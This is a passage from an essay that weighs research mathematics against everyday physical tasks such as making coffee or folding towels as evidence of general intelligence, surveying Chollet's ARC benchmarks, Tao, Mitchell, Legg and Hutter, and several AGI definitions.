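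Brooks makes a more modest point that survives this objection. He writes that it would be unfair to say an elephant has no intelligence worth studying because it doesn't play chess. He is right, but an elephant's intelligence shows best when it solves problems. Moravec reports that elephants whose owners had hung bells on them stuffed the bells with mud so that they could steal bananas at night. The story is an anecdote, but it impresses us because the elephants thought of silencing the bells, since any elephant can pick up mud.

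### Skill that nobody can write down

Another reason to take ordinary skill seriously is that, as the philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), "we can know more than we can tell". Most people can pick a friend's face out of a crowd but couldn't describe it well enough for a stranger to do the same. They can ride a bicycle without being able to explain how they balance.

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus made a similar argument against AI in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). The programs of the time followed explicit rules. Dreyfus argued that people cope with everyday situations through a practical sense of what matters in them, and that no set of rules could replace this sense, because we also need to know when each rule applies. A rule for gripping cups firmly needs an exception for paper cups, which needs its own exception for paper cups with lids. Tan and Jaiswal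 (2023), in *The Path to AGI Goes through Embodiment*, give the example "pork belly can be eaten". This is true if the pork is cooked and clean, and if the eater has no allergy or religious objection. Listing every condition would make the statement too unwieldy to use.

In the 1980s the Cyc project set out to write down common sense about everyday objects and actions as logical sentences, and its staff expected to need more than 100 million of them. Moravec remarked that without such knowledge, a medical program might prescribe an antibiotic for a broken bicycle.

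Dreyfus was largely right about programs that follow hand-written rules, for which tacit skills are an obstacle. But a machine that learns from examples doesn't need anyone to write the rules down. Computers now recognise faces, and in 2016 the program AlphaGo beat one of the world's best players at Go, a game whose experts often can't fully explain their moves.

Mathematics relies on tacit knowledge, just as housework does. Every step of a finished proof is explicit, but sensing which of twenty possible routes to a theorem is worth a month's work takes judgement that nobody can fully spell out. So does forming a hypothesis about something poorly understood. Polanyi's point is therefore a reason to respect both kinds of task. Physical tasks may still be harder to learn from examples because fewer examples exist, but that is a difference in training data, not in the kind of knowledge the tasks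 require.

### Whether abstract thought depends on a body

A bolder argument is that all other abilities depend on physical ability. Supporters of embodied cognition hold that the mind depends closely on the body. George Lakoff and Mark Johnson proposed that reason grows out of bodily experience rather than abstract laws, as Paolo, Gonzalez-Billandon and Kégl recount in *Position* (2024). For example, we use physical terms for abstract things when we speak of grasping an idea or of prices going up. Lakoff and the cognitive scientist Rafael Núñez later extended the theory to mathematics, tracing addition to the experience of putting collections of objects together. If they are right, a machine that can't handle objects lacks the experience from which abstract thought develops.

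Paolo and colleagues cite an experiment that Richard Held and Alan Hein published in 1963. They put pairs of kittens on a carousel, which one kitten turned by walking while the other rode. Both saw much the same things, but only the kitten that walked developed normal vision. This is good evidence that seeing develops through acting, but much weaker evidence about reasoning, which the experiment didn't test. Children with severe spinal muscular atrophy, who have never crawled, seem to develop normal intelligence.

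Chemero (2023), in *LLMs differ from human cognition because they are not embodied*, applies this approach to language models, arguing that, however impressive, they can't replace scientific theories of cognition, which have to deal with people as embodied, social animals living among tools and other people. That may well be right, but it is a claim about how language models differ from us. An octopus's brain forms a ring around its gullet and evolved separately from ours, yet people readily call octopuses clever. To conclude that language models aren't generally intelligent, we would need to show that their differences from us limit what they can do.

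The Riemann proof makes it harder to show that abstract thought requires a body of its own, at least in mathematics, because Claude, a language model without one, found the proof. Defenders of the theory can reply that Claude learned from text written by people who had bodies, and so relied on the results of their experience. This is plausible, but it makes the theory an account of where abstract thought first came from. If a machine can acquire such thought by reading, its clumsiness with towels is no reason to think it doesn't understand mathematics.

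Paolo and colleagues also want embodiment to provide more than the ability to do chores. They think language models don't really care about truth, and that an agent would come to care about it by having to sustain itself in a world that resists it. But their definition of embodiment is broad enough to include a network router that senses traffic and adapts to it. Since a router can't make a bed, their argument doesn't support using bed-making as the test.

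### The coffee test

In Steve Wozniak's test, a machine has to go into a home it has never seen and make a cup of coffee. It has to find the kitchen, then the coffee, which might be in a cupboard, the freezer or an unmarked tin. It has to recognise a coffee maker of an unfamiliar design and work out where the water goes, whether it takes a filter and which button starts it. Then it has to pull open a stiff lid, measure the grounds and carry a full jug without spilling. If the filter collapses or all the mugs are dirty, it has to notice and deal with it.

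A long chain of steps is much harder to complete than any single step. Suppose the job takes 20 steps and the robot gets each one right 95% of the time, independently of the others. It will finish without an error in about 36% of its attempts (0.95^20). If it can notice and repair half of its errors, each step effectively succeeds 97.5% of the time, and the success rate rises to about 60%. The ability to recover from mistakes therefore matters a great deal, and a demonstration in which nothing goes wrong doesn't test it.

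People who favour this test think it is harder to pass by narrow means than a mathematical one. The machine receives an open problem as an exact statement, and nothing outside the statement can change the answer. In a stranger's kitchen, a robot has to decide what is relevant, and its builder can't foresee everything that might be. In *Robots That Rove*, Moravec imagines telling a robot to go down a hall, enter the third door and bring back a cup. Someone has covered the second door with posters and the light is poor, so the robot misses it and heads through the fourth door instead of the third. That door leads to a stairwell, and the robot can't use stairs. A programmer can add a routine that detects drops, as Moravec does, but a moving robot will keep meeting combinations of circumstances that nobody planned for.

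Tan and Jaiswal add that the real world is unpredictable, never repeats itself exactly and keeps changing while a machine thinks. They believe most discerning AI researchers won't be fully convinced that AGI has been achieved until a system has operated a robot successfully for a long time in live, uncontrolled conditions. They point to children, who know much less than a language model but get about in the world without anyone retraining them.

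Their argument doesn't establish that real-world performance is the truer measure of intelligence, however. They reason that superhuman game-playing and wide formal knowledge failed to convince people, and that passing written tests of common sense wouldn't fully convince them either, but the shortcomings of three tests don't show that a fourth will succeed. Their forecast about what would convince people has also met some exceptions. In early 2026, Chen and colleagues declared that human-level intelligence had been achieved, without requiring a robot.

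Herbert, a robot built in Brooks's own laboratory, gives a better reason to doubt that physical tasks resist narrow solutions. It wandered around offices, went up to people's desks and took their empty soda cans. It coped with many different cluttered desks, and if someone handed it a can, it carried on as though it had picked the can up itself. Yet Herbert had no plan and no map, and the modules that produced its behaviour didn't communicate with one another. The arm started searching when the wheels stopped turning, and the hand closed when something broke a beam of light between its fingers. Anyone watching would have seen search, recognition, handling and adaptation, but the robot could only collect cans.

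Making coffee is much harder than collecting cans, but a company could still train a robot in ten thousand kitchens until it could cope with most unfamiliar ones. The robot might then make excellent coffee but be unable to hang up a coat. The difficulty also depends on the kitchen, because a capsule machine is much easier for a robot to use than a stovetop pot. To guard against such narrow training, testers could choose the chore after the engineers have finished their work, and choose a different one for each home. That would be a much better test, but mostly because of the variety of chores.

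### Knowing what to do and being able to do it

Kirsh's reply to Brooks helps to separate the parts of such a task that need concepts from those that don't. Kirsh accepts that a startling amount of skilled activity, including walking, juggling and tying shoelaces, can happen without thought, but sees limits once a creature needs concepts. For Kirsh, having a concept means being able to pick out what different things have in common, recognise that other things might share it, and combine the concept with others when considering what isn't the case. A person can grip a mug without these abilities, but seems to need all of them to work out that a strange steel cylinder must be a coffee maker and that the water probably goes in the bottom.

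A robot can fail the coffee test by dropping the mug or by pouring water into the toaster, but only the second failure casts much doubt on its general intelligence.

Tan and Jaiswal object to this division. If we set aside motor control as mere robotics, they argue, we could set aside vision and language in the same way, until AGI meant only abstract planning. They also doubt that planning can work on its own, because a planner can't choose a workable route through a building without knowing how tall the robot is and how much weight the floor will bear. This is a fair warning against excluding the hard parts of the task by definition. But a system can know that a doorway is too low without having the motor control to duck under it.

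One way to test the division is to have a volunteer act as an AI system's hands. The system could watch an unfamiliar kitchen through a camera worn by the volunteer and give instructions, which the volunteer would follow exactly. Success would show that the system could find things, understand appliances and recover from mistakes, regardless of how well it could control a gripper. But people can't follow instructions that literally. A volunteer told to pick up an egg will adjust their grip by touch without noticing, and the AI will get credit for handling an egg that it might have crushed by itself.

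## The case against both: no single achievement shows generality

A robot may succeed at chores because it has practised in ten thousand kitchens, and a language model may succeed at proofs because it has read a great deal of mathematics. In either case, the success would be little evidence of how the machine would handle anything else. Several researchers conclude that neither proofs nor chores can show general intelligence, but their reasons are independent of one another. François Chollet holds that skill at a task is the wrong thing to measure. Terence Tao grants that AI can solve many kinds of problem but thinks it does so by means that fall short of intelligence. Melanie Mitchell argues that a machine that succeeds at one task may fail at a very similar one. Judah Goldfeder and three colleagues deny that even people are generally intelligent.

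### Skill that developers can buy

Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, wrote in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) that "there is no task X such that skill at X demonstrates intelligence". He allows one exception, a task that consists of learning many different skills.

Chollet argues that a strong human chess player must have learned the game using abilities that would also have let them learn many other things. A program's developers can instead give it skill by building in what they know or by supplying huge amounts of data, and neither method necessarily improves its ability to deal with anything new.

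Chess programs show how built-in knowledge can produce skill without generality. In 1973 the AI pioneer Allen Newell observed that chess involves planning, evaluation and several kinds of learning. People do use these abilities to play, but IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997 by searching through possible moves, and it could do nothing except play chess. OpenAI Five, which played the video game Dota 2, is Chollet's example of skill that comes from training data. It practised for the equivalent of 45,000 years and beat top human players. When OpenAI let the public play against it, people who were not champions found ways to beat it reliably within days. It could play only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters.

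Chollet therefore defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills. Simplified, a system's score on one task is

skill × generalization difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

and its intelligence is the average of such scores over a range of tasks, each weighted by how much we value it. Priors are what the system knows about the task before training. Experience is the relevant new information that it receives during training. Chollet measures both against the length of the shortest computer program that would do the task well enough, so priors of 0.2 mean that the system starts with a fifth of the solution.

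Generalization difficulty is the share of that solution still missing after training, even given the original system and the simplest program that gets every training example right. Suppose a program has to label points on a line as true or false, and has seen that −0.75 is false and 0.15 is true. The simple rule "true if greater than zero" fits both examples. If the next point is −0.1 and the right answer is "true", that rule fails, but a program that stored both examples and copied the label of the nearer one would succeed. When the simplest rule from training also works in the test, the difficulty is zero and the task adds nothing to the score, however well the system does.

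For example, two systems might reach the same skill on a task with a difficulty of 0.5, both starting with priors of 0.2. If one needs experience of 0.3, its score is its skill multiplied by 0.5 ÷ (0.2 + 0.3), or 1. The other scores half as much if it needs experience of 0.8, though anyone who looked only at skill would rate them equal.

The Riemann proof does fairly well on the top half of this formula, because neither Claude nor anyone at Anthropic had the proof beforehand, so the generalization difficulty was probably high. But nobody knows the value of the bottom half. Claude had learned from a vast amount of human writing, including mathematics, and we can't calculate how much of the solution came from that writing, because there is no general method for finding the shortest program that solves a problem. The proof is also only one task, and the formula averages over many. Folding a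 towel has the same problems, and if the robot trained on thousands of similar towels, the generalization difficulty is also low.

Chollet also ranks systems by how far they can go beyond their training. A system at the lowest level of generalization handles new examples of a familiar task. The next level, "broad generalization", means handling a whole category of related tasks, including situations that the system's creators could not have foreseen. The top level is the ability to take on entirely new kinds of task, and only this counts as general intelligence. Chollet puts a robot that could pass Wozniak's coffee test on the middle level. Hundreds of solutions to open problems from different branches of mathematics seem to belong there too. On this scale, research mathematics and household competence are about equally good evidence, but both are one level below general intelligence.

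Efficient learning may not be what people mean by intelligence. One speaker in the dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts that learning efficiently is a sign of intelligence but doubts that the everyday idea reduces to it. Under Chollet's definition, a machine that left the factory already able to do every job a person can do would score close to zero, because it had nothing left to learn, yet most people would call it generally intelligent. Chollet doesn't claim that his is the one true definition. It is most useful for the narrower purpose of predicting what a system will do on a task that nobody prepared it for.

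### What happened to Chollet's own test

Chollet designed a benchmark, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), to measure learning instead of skill. Each puzzle shows about three pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The puzzles require only knowledge that Chollet thinks people are born with or acquire very early, such as that objects persist and that small numbers can be compared. In 2020 the winner of the first competition solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles, mostly by brute-force search.

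Language models later did much better, but for a while their success seemed to depend on knowledge from their training. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a report on that year's competition, concluded that the best models' reasoning was still limited by how much their knowledge covered, and that this had led to new forms of contamination, in which training reveals part of a test.

The third version, ARC-AGI-3, came out in March 2026. It consists of small turn-based games without instructions, so players have to discover the rules and the goal by acting. The score depends on whether a player finishes and how many actions they need, which brings the test close to Chollet's definition. People could solve every game, while the best AI models scored under 1%.

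Six months later OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard setup and 99.9% on one adapted to OpenAI's models, according to *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests. In November GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on the adapted one. Other companies' models scored nearly as high, with ARC Prize's *Results* listing Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%.

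The two setups differ in what the model can remember. In the standard one, it keeps only the notes it chooses to write. The adapted one also preserves its private reasoning between requests and summarises long histories. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* argues that discarding this reasoning had made it hard for the earlier GPT-5.6 to learn during a game, and that OpenAI's models don't work that way in ordinary use. The complaint is reasonable, because nobody made the human players forget their reasoning after each move. But those players relied on their own memory, and ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should manage with the notes alone. Even on the standard setup alone, the rise from under 1% to 70.3% in eight months is very large.

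The number of actions is more striking than the score. ARC Prize had tested about 500 members of the public and expected AI to need far more exploration than they did, even once it could finish the games. But on 96% of levels, Astra, running on the adapted setup, used fewer actions than the median person who finished, and on average it used about half as many. It wrote down each game's rules in a compact notation of its own and used them to plan. In 2019 Chollet compared deep-learning systems to a lookup table that returns the most similar stored case, though he allowed that their successors might generalize better. That comparison doesn't fit a system that learns an unfamiliar game in fewer actions than most people.

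A supporter of Chollet's definition can still object that the test doesn't control for priors. Chollet wrote that systems with more built-in knowledge than people have should not take such a test, and Astra started with far more. Developers have also known the format since March, so they could write thousands of practice games like the hidden ones, and no one could tell from the score alone.

In a post, ARC Prize called the result meaningful progress towards generalization but said it was "not claiming that it is AGI". Chollet was among the post's reviewers, and his co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet", as The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports. Their reason is that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world. They had warned at the launch, before any machine had passed, that a perfect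 score would not prove AGI.

But if the low scores in March counted as evidence against general intelligence, the high scores in November should count as some evidence for it. How much they should raise our estimate of these systems' generality depends on how closely the games resemble other things people learn. The games don't seem to resemble handling objects very closely, since GPT-6 Astra, which beat most people at learning them, failed most of its trials with a simulated two-armed robot. Even a test of learning, the one kind of task that Chollet exempts from his rule, covers only what the testers chose to include.

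### Cleverness without intelligence

Tao, a Fields Medal-winning mathematician, accepts more breadth in AI than Chollet did in 2019. In a December 2025 post, he doubted that current tools could reach genuine AGI but thought that "artificial general cleverness", the ability to solve broad classes of complex problems by "somewhat ad hoc means", was becoming a reality. Those means might involve chance or brute force, be unreliable or impossible to interpret, or be traceable to similar tricks in the training data. Tao thinks that cleverness and intelligence tend to go together in people but not in AI, which companies often optimise for cleverness.

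He also noted that such systems do best when strict checking filters out their mistakes. Suppose a system finds a correct proof in 1% of its independent attempts. With a perfect checker and 500 attempts, it has a better than 99% chance of producing a correct proof (1 − 0.99^500). Without the checker, 99 of every 100 proofs it offers are wrong. The published result looks the same whether it came from this system or from one that is nearly always right.

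Tao's main pieces from the autumn of 2026 concern what mathematics is for more than whether machines are intelligent. On 9 September Willison (2026) quoted Tao's worry that people are mining good open problems "in a non-renewable fashion". Two days later Tao and 24 other Fields medallists published a declaration, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026). They acknowledged that language models can solve major problems in many fields, but called solving problems only a "tool and proxy" for understanding and warned that producing true-or-false answers ever faster could damage mathematics. In October, introducing his lecture *Math 2.0* (Tao, 2026), Tao criticised the "excessive emphasis" on having AI solve open problems automatically.

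The declaration's signatories write that solving a famous problem used to be a certain sign of new insights and interesting methods. If a machine can now solve one by other means, the sign has become less reliable, which bears on whether such problems are a fair measure. The signatories don't deny that the machines have ideas, however. They write of "AI-conceived ideas" that need mathematicians to develop them, and complain that companies announce solutions too hastily for anyone to isolate the new methods.

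Tao's distinction between cleverness and intelligence, as he states it, is hard to test. His description of cleverness fits an answer found by uninterpretable means, where nobody can tell how the system got there, and also an answer that somebody traces to a similar trick in the training data. It would clearly exclude only an answer that people could trace to a new and general idea. Human mathematicians also borrow tricks, try many things that fail, and often can't explain where an idea came from.

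Researchers could still test parts of it. They could take away the checker and see how often the system's first complete proof is right, or how well it can tell its good proofs from its bad ones. They could also count the failed attempts behind each success, and see whether the system reuses an idea from one proof to solve a problem in another field, as a person who understood the idea might. A system that did well on all of these tests would be hard to dismiss as merely clever. The ARC-AGI-3 results offer some evidence of this kind, since random play would have needed far more actions than Astra took. But the games are small, and the same model might work quite differently when it searches for a proof.

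### When one skill doesn't predict the next

Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, is concerned more with what we can infer from a machine's answers than with how it gets them. Like Karpathy, she thinks abilities don't go together in AI as they do in people. In *Jagged Intelligence*, published in The Yale Review, she applies this even to very similar skills. If success doesn't carry over between two similar problems, we have even less reason to expect it to carry over from number theory to housework.

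One of her examples comes from researchers at Apple, who added irrelevant details to simple word problems. In one, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit smaller than average. The answer is 190, because the size of the kiwis doesn't matter. All the models they tested did substantially worse on the altered problems than on the originals. A child who could solve the original might also get the altered version wrong, but we wouldn't expect a mathematics olympiad medalist to.

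Mitchell also describes a neural network that classified skin lesions accurately, partly by detecting rulers in the photographs, because doctors had measured malignant lesions more often. Tests written for people don't rule out such shortcuts, because they depend on assumptions about people. A bar exam, for example, is designed for candidates who haven't memorised large parts of the internet.

She recommends the methods that psychologists use to study babies and animals, which can't explain themselves either. Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), which introduces an interview with her, mentions a horse from the early 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic. The horse, Clever Hans, tapped out answers with his hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Hans stopped tapping when he noticed small changes in the questioner's posture, and failed when the questioner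 didn't know the answer.

Open problems have that control built in, because nobody who poses one knows the solution. Mitchell's warning about wrong reasons therefore applies less to the Riemann proof than to most benchmarks. Her point about prediction still applies fully, because a machine that finds a proof for the right reasons might fail at something that looks easier to us. Similarly, a robot that folds towels well might be unable to fold a shirt.

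Her evidence is mostly about older models, and it depends on what we count as similar. Two versions of a kiwi problem look almost identical to people but may draw on different things a model has learned, while tasks that look unrelated to us may draw on much of the same learning. An uneven ability profile may therefore be more predictable than it looks. To find out, researchers have to measure how machines' scores on different tasks correlate, instead of assuming that they follow the human pattern or no pattern.

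### Whether people are general

Mitchell assumes that human abilities are a useful point of comparison. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) argue that human intelligence isn't general in any meaningful way. They say evolution adapted us to the tasks our survival depended on, and we think of these as "everything" because we can't perceive our blind spots. If so, neither open mathematical problems nor everyday physical tasks have any special standing as tests of general intelligence, because both are just things humans happen to care about.

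Their main example is Magnus Carlsen, often considered the best chess player in history. They argue that he is good at chess only by human standards, because an ordinary computer can run a program that plays far better. Chollet gives similar examples. People can find a short route through a handful of points almost perfectly by eye, but do badly when asked for the longest route. They are good at fitting shapes together in two dimensions, worse in three, and effectively helpless in four.

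Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk objected that an earlier version of this argument confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. They hold that a brain is general because, given enough time, memory and data, it could learn anything a computer can compute. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real people have limited time, memory and attention, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. This is a good answer, because we learn little about what people can do from what they could do with unlimited memory.

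Goldfeder and colleagues also rely on the "no free lunch" theorem, which states that all problem-solving methods do equally well on average across all possible problems. But most of those problems have no pattern, so no method could do better than guessing. Chollet points out that the world people and robots live in is full of patterns. The theorem doesn't rule out a method that works well on nearly all the problems in that world.

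The remaining dispute is about the word "general". Goldfeder and colleagues think it is a contradiction to call human intelligence general "in a limited sense", as Chollet does. But people often use the word this way. A general hospital doesn't treat horses, and a general store doesn't sell aircraft. Chollet compares intelligence with physical fitness. Even the fittest person would die at once on the surface of Venus, but fitness is still a useful idea because people who run well also tend to be better than average at swimming and climbing. A single event isn't enough to measure fitness, but fitness is still worth measuring even though fish swim better than people.

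People need some word for breadth across the tasks they care about. Someone deciding whether a machine could look after an elderly parent wants to know how well it handles medicines, meals, conversation and falls. They don't need it to have abilities that humans lack, such as echolocation.

The replacement that Goldfeder and colleagues propose also depends on the list of human tasks. They define "superhuman adaptable intelligence" as the ability to adapt to outperform people at any task people can do, which includes both proofs and laundry, and to adapt to useful tasks that people can't do. They leave "useful" for others to define, and they would measure this intelligence by how fast a system learns. They also write that the AI that folds our proteins should not be the AI that folds our laundry. That may be good engineering advice, because a specialist can often beat a generalist that has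 the same resources. But if different machines do the two jobs, success at either job doesn't show how adaptable that machine is.

Somebody still has to choose what goes on the human list. A list based on what people do every day would include a lot of cooking and cleaning and almost no number theory, while one based on what people find intellectually impressive would do the opposite. The same AI system could therefore count as generally intelligent by one list and not by the other.

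## How definitions of general intelligence weigh mathematics and physical work

Researchers and companies have written several lists of tasks that a generally intelligent system should be able to do. Some lists give physical tasks no weight, while others require them. The lists agree more about mathematics, since hardly any of them gives research mathematics much weight.

### Every environment a computer could simulate

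Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter tried to avoid choosing a list at all. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), they compared ten definitions of human intelligence and found a common core, which is success at achieving goals in surroundings that one doesn't fully know in advance. They turned it into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(μ, π), summed over every environment μ in E

Here π is the agent, which may be a person or a machine. An environment, μ, is anything that receives the agent's actions and sends back observations and rewards, such as a game of chess or a kitchen. E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. V(μ, π) is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in μ. K(μ) measures the complexity of μ as the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes it. The sum, Υ (upsilon), is the agent's universal intelligence.

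Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight, so an environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of 1/1,024, and one that takes 20 bits has a weight of about one in a million. Legg and Hutter chose this weighting because they think intelligent agents prefer simple explanations. For example, most people asked to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 answer 10. The expression 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces those four numbers but gives 58 as the fifth, which few people would call the intelligent answer.

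The formula favours neither mathematics nor physical work. The agent can have any sensors and limbs, or none, and proving theorems in Lean and making a bed are just two of infinitely many environments. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, yet an agent's score depends almost completely on the simpler ones. A hundred bits is about a dozen typed characters, and nobody could describe Lean's rules or a furnished room that briefly in an ordinary programming language. Proving the Riemann hypothesis or making a bed perfectly would therefore leave the score practically unchanged.

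K depends on the choice of language. Someone could invent a language with a one-letter command for "furnished kitchen", and kitchens would then carry a lot of weight. Legg and Hutter acknowledged that changing the language can change which of two agents scores higher. They suggested using only simple languages but had found no elegant solution.

Nobody can calculate Υ, because there is no general method for finding the shortest program. Chollet's definition has the same problem. Researchers could only estimate Υ, for example by testing the agent in randomly generated environments. Legg and Hutter don't think a definition has to be practical. If mathematicians defined a random sequence as one that passed a particular set of tests, someone could construct a perfectly regular sequence that passed them all. Similarly, if intelligence were defined as proving ten particular theorems or doing ten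 particular chores, someone could build a system that did all ten without being intelligent.

The formula gives low scores to systems that excel at only one task. Legg and Hutter argue that the chess computer Deep Blue would score lower than a very simple program that keeps a table of which actions have earned rewards, because the simple program can exploit patterns in many environments. But they are unsure how well people would score, since much of the brain is specialised for information from human senses. This uncertainty makes the formula of little help in judging whether a machine has reached the human level.

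### Physical ability as an optional extra

Most later definitions use people as the standard. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein, Legg and colleagues, 2023) classifies systems by how well they perform and how wide a range of tasks they can do. According to the summary in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), a "Competent" system performs at least as well as the median skilled adult on most tasks, an "Expert" system reaches the 90th percentile, a "Virtuoso" system reaches the 99th, and a "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone. A system that reaches one of these levels in only one field counts as narrow, so AlphaGo is a Virtuoso at Go but not an AGI.

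Morris and colleagues require only that AGI perform cognitive tasks and "metacognitive" ones, such as learning a new skill. An online map of their argument, also called *Levels of AGI*, quotes their position that physical ability "increases a system's generality" but isn't a prerequisite for AGI. They allow that a system may need a body to learn what some cognitive tasks require. If so, a system without one would perform poorly on those tasks, and testers wouldn't need to examine the body separately.

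Mathematics has no special status in this scheme either. Morris and colleagues want tests to consist of tasks that people value, even when these are harder to score automatically. That is a reason not to overrate theorem-proving just because Lean can check proofs automatically. The same criterion would favour household chores if the scheme counted physical tasks.

The weak point is the word "most". Legg and Ben Goertzel had earlier described AGI as a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people typically do. The Decoder notes that this doesn't specify which tasks or which people. Morris and colleagues specify the people by using percentiles of skilled adults, but they don't provide a complete list of tasks, so nobody can say exactly when a system has mastered most of them.

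Legg now also uses the term "minimal AGI" for an agent that can do the kinds of cognitive things people can typically do. Typical people can't solve open problems, and the definition covers only cognitive tasks, so a system could reach minimal AGI without doing research mathematics or physical work. At the other extreme, one of the definitions collected in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) requires an AI to surpass the smartest humans at every human cognitive skill, so research mathematics is necessary but not sufficient.

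### Scores built from human abilities

In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) define AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They score systems from 0% to 100% across ten categories, each worth up to 10 percentage points: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, vision, hearing and speed. The categories come from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which groups human abilities by how people's scores on different tests correlate. Hendrycks and colleagues chose equal weights to reward breadth, though they say other weights could be reasonable.

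The mathematics category has five parts worth two points each: arithmetic, algebra, geometry, probability and calculus. OpenAI's GPT-5 already had all ten points when the definition came out in October 2025, so no later proof by an AI, even of the Riemann hypothesis, could raise that part of the score. GPT-5 scored 57% overall, and its predecessor GPT-4 scored 27%. These models are old, but their scores show how the method works. GPT-5's full marks in mathematics couldn't make up for its zero in storing long-term memories.

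Hendrycks and colleagues give no points for motor skill or touch, because they want to measure the mind, not "the quality of its actuators or sensors". They do test some of the knowledge that housework requires. For example, they ask what happens if you drop a glass bottle on concrete, whether the refrigerator is to your left or right when you face the kitchen window, and what path a zipper should follow to close a suitcase. A system could therefore lose points if it fails at chores because it misunderstands objects, but not if it fails only because its gripper slips.

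Hendrycks and colleagues left movement out of their definition, though the theory they used didn't require this. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), a standard version of the theory lists 16 broad abilities, including touch, the sense of one's own movement, and physical coordination. They dropped six physical or sensory abilities. If they had kept all 16 and weighted them equally, those six would make up 37.5% of the score and mathematics 6.25%.

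*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) identifies an advantage of using an existing theory. The categories were fixed before anyone tested a machine, so nobody can quietly narrow the list to those in which a favoured system does well. But the theory describes how abilities vary among people. Nearly everyone can fold a towel, and an ability that varies so little will barely show up in correlations across people, however much intelligence it takes.

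How the scores are combined also matters. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) notes that the total is an ordinary average, so strength in one category can offset weakness in another. In *From Checklists to Clusters*, Reynolds (2025) doubts that a system that cannot retain new information could be generally intelligent, however well it scores elsewhere. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that the total can mislead and recommend publishing the ten separate scores with it. A stricter method would be to multiply the ten scores together and take the tenth root, so that a zero in any category would make the total zero. If motor skill were added to this method as an eleventh category, any system without a working body would get a total of zero.

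*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) draws on the same theory of human abilities but gives half of its generality score to sensory and motor ability, citing evidence that the body is central to human cognition. The other half is the average of scores for quantitative, fluid (dealing with new problems), visual and verbal reasoning, so quantitative reasoning makes up an eighth of the total. A machine that can't perceive or move can't score above 50%. Under Hendrycks and colleagues' rules, a machine needs vision and hearing to score 100%, but it doesn't need limbs or a sense of touch.

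Google DeepMind's newer scheme leaves open how much mathematics and physical tasks should count. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, list ten abilities that they expect to matter for general intelligence, including perception, attention, learning, memory and reasoning. The group, which includes Legg and Meredith Ringel Morris, the first author of the "Levels" paper, criticizes earlier efforts for failing to cover the full breadth of human cognition and for comparing machines with people too loosely. Mathematics isn't one of the ten, though it would presumably come under reasoning. Physical tasks could come under "generation", which covers producing actions as well as text and speech. How much they count will depend on the tests. When Burnell and Kelly (2026), in *Measuring progress toward AGI*, announced the scheme in March, they also launched a competition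 for outsiders to build those tests.

### Paid work and physical work

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. The company wanted to describe the point at which AI would transform society, and a definition based on work suits that purpose better than one based on exams. It weights each activity by its share of the economy. Very few people earn a living by proving theorems, so research mathematics counts for little by itself, even though its results can be extremely valuable later.

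Physical work counts for much more than mathematics, but a system that can't do it might still qualify. In the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' survey of employers for May 2023, roughly a third of employees worked in food preparation, cleaning and groundskeeping, construction, repair, production, transport or farming. They received about a quarter of total pay, because most of these jobs pay less than average. To outperform people at half of all work, a system that can do none of these jobs would have to outperform them at three quarters of the rest if we measure work by number of employees (0.5 ÷ 0.67), or two thirds if we measure it by pay (0.5 ÷ 0.75). These estimates understate what the system would need, because nurses, care assistants and surgeons also work with their hands.

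Most housework is unpaid, so the economic definition gives it hardly any weight. Making a bed counts when a hotel pays someone to do it but not when people make their own. The work is equally difficult either way, which suggests that economic value is a poor guide to how much intelligence a task takes.

Hendrycks and colleagues object to economic definitions for a related reason. They cite reports that OpenAI and Microsoft had treated AGI as an AI that could generate $100 billion in profit, and point out that the iPhone has generated billions without being intelligent. They use a separate term, "Replacement AI", for an AI that does almost all tasks, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people. By their definitions, AGI could arrive while people still did most physical work, such as plumbing.

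Some roboticists make physical work central to their definition of general intelligence. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey that a team at the Shanghai AI Laboratory published in October, defines "physical AGI" as a system that combines broad understanding and reasoning with reliable action, and can solve unfamiliar real-world problems in many fields about as well as capable people. The team includes physical action because a system can learn by acting as well as apply what it already knows. For example, when a drawer won't open, it may be latched or jammed, or the robot may have a poor grip. The robot can't tell which by looking, but it might find out by tugging carefully.

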